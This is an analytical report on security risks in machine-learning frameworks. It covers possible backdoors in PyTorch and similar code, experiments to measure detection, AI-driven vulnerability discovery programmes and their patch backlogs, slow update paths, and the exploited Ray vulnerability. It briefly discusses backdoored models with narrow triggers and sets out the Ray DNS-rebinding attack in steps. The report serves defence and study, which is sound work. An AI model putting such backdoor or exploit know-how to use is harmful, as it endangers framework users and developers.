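No attack of this kind on PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX appears to be publicly known, and such attacks are probably rare. The criminals behind the recent package attacks mostly wanted credentials, which they could use or sell at once. An attacker who wants a backdoored model can train one and upload it to a public site, without spending years gaining the trust of a framework's maintainers. A backdoor in a framework would also have to keep working despite constant changes to the surrounding code, and its author would still need a way to get the trigger into a victim's inputs.

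On the other hand, a backdoor in a framework could affect an unusually large number of victims. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, judged that poisoned code could affect more victims than any other kind of backdoor attack they reviewed. In the xz case, somebody worked for years on a single backdoor, which was found partly by luck. A successful attack on numerical code might leave no evidence for the public to find.

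Evidence from model-sharing sites doesn't show whether a deliberate backdoor in numerical code would be caught. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner raised security warnings about 51,700 models on the Hugging Face Hub, some for structures that resemble backdoors. But these warnings concern models, not the frameworks that run them, and no public analysis has shown that any of the suspected backdoors can be triggered.

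How reassuring the lack of known cases is depends on how often existing checks would expose a backdoor. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a framework contains one at 10%. If the checks would have exposed it half the time, hearing of no discovery should lower the estimate to

(0.10 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 5%.

If the chance that they would have exposed it was one in ten, the estimate falls only to 9%. The lack of reports is real evidence against a crude backdoor that lowers accuracy for many users, because someone would probably have found it, but it is weak evidence against a narrow trigger like ImpNet's, which would probably go unnoticed.

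### Measuring the chance of detection

Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements by planting faults in a private copy of a framework, which should never reach real users, and recording who finds them. The faults should cover training code, compilers, random numbers and ordinary kernels, and range from obvious to very subtle. Some should be in the source and others only in the built wheel, because rebuilding from the source can detect only faults that were added to the wheel.

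Reviewers would receive the planted changes mixed in with many genuine ones, and would have about as much time as maintainers normally do. They would agree beforehand to take part in a study of code review without learning its exact purpose, because people who know a backdoor is present will look harder. Separate teams would run fuzzers, attempt proofs, rebuild the package and recompute results. Each team would also receive untouched copies so that the researchers could count false alarms, because a tool that finds every backdoor is useless if it also flags every other change.

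Even a small experiment could identify a poor method. If a method found none of 20 randomly chosen faults of one type, the researchers could be 95% confident that it would find fewer than about 14% of such faults. They would need many more faults to measure small differences between good methods.

The planted faults would have to resemble those of a capable attacker, which is difficult to guarantee. One solution is to have a separate team design the faults, reward it for each one that goes undetected, and let it try again after seeing how the reviewers and tools found the others. A method that did well in the first round but badly in the second would offer little protection against a patient attacker like Jia Tan.

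## Whether faults are fixed as fast as they are found

Finding a fault protects users only after maintainers fix it and users install the fix. The AI companies that now search for faults on a large scale expect their discoveries to make software safer eventually. Sceptics point to long lists of unrepaired faults and to the many users who keep old versions. Figures from 2026, when AI models began to find faults much faster, partly support both sides.

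### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is unusually good at finding security faults. It called the programme Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the search method:

1. The researchers put a project and its source code in a container with no internet connection.
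2. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a fault.
3. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest ranked. Each copy reads the code, guesses where a fault might be and runs the program to test the guess.
4. Another copy reads the resulting reports and filters out faults that are real but unimportant.

A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old fault. The model also found a 16-year-old fault in the video library FFmpeg that years of fuzzing had missed.

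Six outside security firms then check some findings by hand and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to the maintainers without this check. The table shows the totals for open-source projects. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from the company's public dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

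| | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible faults found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

In these 164 days, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23 faults a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

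Repairs haven't sped up either. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patched faults in late August. Maintainers therefore patched about 24 a week before then and 21 a week afterwards. Over the same two periods, the models' new findings rose from about 230 a week to about 1,200.

Part of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a fault. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November but had passed on only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed faults are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

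### How serious the backlog is

Not all of the 4,458 unpatched reports describe dangerous faults. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 had no outside check and may include false alarms. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and faults that maintainers won't fix. Anthropic also removed many duplicates from the November totals, so those totals aren't strictly comparable with May's.

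Maintainers often rate the faults as less serious than Claude does. Among findings rated by both, Garrity found that Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, high and critical, while maintainers put 51.3% there. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of cases. The maintainers' view probably deserves more weight, because they know which parts of their code an attacker can reach. Of the five findings Mythos reported in the data-transfer tool curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

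Outsiders can't yet check most of these figures. Garrity found only 202 fixed faults in the dashboard's detailed list, although its summary lists 421. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) thought it strange that so few faults had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since attackers could exploit the faults. It instead publishes a hash of each finding, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody has changed the details.

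In May, Anthropic attributed the small number of patches partly to timing, because maintainers usually get 90 days before the details become public. The 90-day period no longer explains the delay for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for faults reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of that batch after more than five months. The figure is rough because of the duplicates and because maintainers sometimes fix a fault without announcing it.

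### When the searchers also write the patches

In June, OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, in which engineers check each finding and help write the fix. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers check the findings manually because the models produce many false positives.

An undated count on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page shows 858 issues in 41 projects and 143 accepted patches. By early November, Trail of Bits had counted 2,055 issues in 72 projects and 472 accepted patches. The share of issues with an accepted patch rose from 17% to 23%, but the number without one more than doubled, from 715 to 1,583. The share for Glasswing's reports was 12%, although the two programmes may count faults differently.

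Maintainers had accepted 70% of the engineers' 679 patches, and the rest were still open. The other 1,376 issues had no patch. The programme therefore mainly lacked people to write patches, not maintainers willing to accept them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) argues that finding faults is now the easy part, and that most of the effort goes into confirming them, judging their severity and repairing them. Trail of Bits sells this kind of work, but the counts support its argument.

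Google's CodeMender tool writes repairs automatically. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. The number of fixes alone doesn't show whether the backlog of unfixed faults is growing. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* announces funding to help maintainers handle AI-generated findings.

### How much maintainers can handle

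Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Poor reports from other people make this worse. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* also describes maintainers complaining of too many low-quality reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) notes that an Open Source Security Foundation group is preparing guidance on handling such reports.

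Repairs can be quick when somebody has the time. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed eight faults reported by Trail of Bits within hours. Companies that used Claude to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 faults in three weeks. Anthropic says these companies patched faster than open-source projects mainly because they were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. It also reports that a serious fault found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only faults that already have a patch, so it makes repairs look faster than they are.

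### The frameworks themselves

None of the CVE records Anthropic listed on 2 November was for PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. This is only weak evidence that its models found no vulnerabilities in them, because Anthropic names a project only when the disclosure period ends.

In three fuzzing studies, developers had confirmed 76 faults in machine-learning frameworks but fixed only 19 of them (25%) by the time the researchers published.

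Some faults also remain unfixed after they become public. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) describes a low-severity fault in how PyTorch 2.10.0 loads models in its pt2 format. Someone had proposed a fix, but according to the entry, published in March, the project had not reacted. PyTorch's policy of treating untrusted models as untrusted code may be the reason.

### From the fix to the user's machine

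A fix in PyTorch's source code usually reaches users only with the next release. Releases come out about eight weeks apart, and for version 2.13 the maintainers planned to create the release branch about four weeks before publication. On that schedule, a fix made just before the branch is created takes about four weeks to reach users, and one made just after takes about twelve. The maintainers can shorten this by adding an urgent fix to the branch or publishing an extra release.

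The new wheel doesn't change any existing containers. Somebody has to rebuild each container image with the new version and restart the programs that use it. A company that gets its images from a supplier has to wait for the supplier to rebuild them.

Linux distributions can add a much longer delay. Debian lists 30 PyTorch faults whose status it has determined, and 26 of them are still in the package for Debian 13, the current stable version. Debian has fixed 16 of those 26 in its development version, including CVE-2026-24747, the memory fault in PyTorch's restricted loader. The other ten are still open in both versions. Debian has marked all 26 as not getting their own security advisories, and it may consider most of them minor.

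As the pepy.tech figures showed, many PyTorch downloads from PyPI are also of old versions. One of these versions, 1.10.2, has none of the security fixes from the 2.x series.

Research teams have good reasons to keep an old version of a framework. A new release may add numbers in a different order or choose different kernels, so a team that upgrades halfway through a project may not know whether a small change in accuracy comes from its own idea or from the upgrade. Anyone repeating a published experiment should ideally use the same version as the original researchers.

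GPU drivers can also delay upgrades. PyTorch's official wheels need particular versions of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, and newer versions of CUDA may need a newer driver. On a shared cluster, usually only the administrators can install one, and the change affects every other team.

### Ray, nine months after the fix

A fault in Ray, a library for distributed computing, shows how serious these delays can be. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) rates the fault's severity at 9.4 out of 10. The entry is dated 26 November 2025, and Ray 2.52.0 fixed the fault.

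Ray accepts commands over the network, so its developers tried to block any that came from a web browser. Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent, the label a browser uses to identify itself, began with "Mozilla". But INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, points out that web standards allow this label to be changed. An attack works like this:

1. A developer who is running Ray opens a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari.
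2. The attacker redirects the page's domain name to the developer's own computer, a trick called DNS rebinding. The browser still treats it as the same website and lets the page send requests there.
3. The page sends Ray a command with a different label, and Ray runs it.

A private network doesn't prevent this, because the request comes from the developer's own browser.

On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the fault to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. By then the fault had been public for almost nine months. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) explains that companies may struggle to find their copies of Ray because people often install it as a Python package inside a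 machine-learning environment. Copies may be on developers' laptops, in containers and on cloud servers.

People who were still running an old version of Ray in August needed to know that they had it and to update it. Better ways of finding faults would not have helped them.

### Updating at once or waiting a few days

Users get conflicting advice about updates. Anthropic urges organisations to test and install patches faster, because AI models make it cheaper and quicker to exploit known faults. PyPI recommends ignoring new releases for a few days, in case they contain malware.

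Recent attacks support waiting briefly before installing a new release. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework and the first malicious version of Ultralytics, and a delay of nearly a week would have avoided torchtriton. Neither delay would have avoided the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks. These are only the attacks that somebody discovered, so they may make waiting look more effective than it is.

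Waiting doesn't depend on other users installing the malware first, because security companies scan new uploads automatically.

The Ray case suggests that a short delay usually does little harm. Someone who waited a week after the fault became public would have updated on 3 December 2025, more than eight months before CISA's warning. But attackers may soon need much less time. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can build working attacks from known faults that many users haven't yet patched. A week could then be too long to wait for a server that anyone on the internet can reach.

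The best policy is to delay installing ordinary releases but to install a release immediately if it fixes a serious fault that affects the user's own system. Users should first confirm the fault in a vulnerability database, because an attacker with a stolen upload token can easily describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix.

### Will the faults run out?

Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did, because developers will use them to fix faults before releasing new code. There are early signs of this. OpenAI reports that three of the five exploitable faults it found in Chrome's JavaScript engine were identified and fixed within days of being introduced.

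Different searchers also increasingly find the same faults. Garrity counted 18 faults that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes one in the encryption library OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. This overlap would be expected if the supply of faults were limited, but it may also arise because similar models find the same easy faults.

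Other evidence suggests that many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. Trail of Bits quotes one maintainer whose project had already been through a security audit and many AI searches, yet Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in it in four days. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. A search with one model may therefore miss many faults that a later model can find.

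Public records fit either forecast. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found that the number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026 and that severe faults at least ten years old were found several times more often than before. These figures don't show how many old faults are left.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose developers add n new faults with each release, and maintainers fix a share p of all the faults present. The total stops changing when the number fixed equals the number added, which happens at

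n / p.

PyTorch accepted 2,995 commits between versions 2.13 and 2.14. If one in 100 added a fault, the release would have gained about 30 faults. If every release gained that many and maintainers fixed 10% of the outstanding faults in each release cycle, the total would settle at about 300. It would settle at about 60 if they fixed 50%, or if they still fixed 10% but caught four out of five new faults before accepting the code. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how checking new code could help as much as repairing old code five times as fast.

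For a real framework, researchers could trace each known fault back to the commit that introduced it, and record when the project received the report and when it published a fix. They would have to include unfixed faults, because an average of completed repairs leaves out the slowest cases. If most newly found faults had been introduced recently, this would suggest that the old ones were running out.

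Another test would be to search one fixed version of PyTorch for faults with each new generation of models. If each generation found fewer additional faults than the last, the forecast that faults will run out would become more credible. If each found hundreds more, maintainers would need much more help with repairs.

To learn whether users were safer, which neither measurement would show, researchers would need to know which versions people are running and how often attackers exploit faults that already have a fix. The reports that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires from manufacturers could provide some of this information, if the authorities publish the totals.
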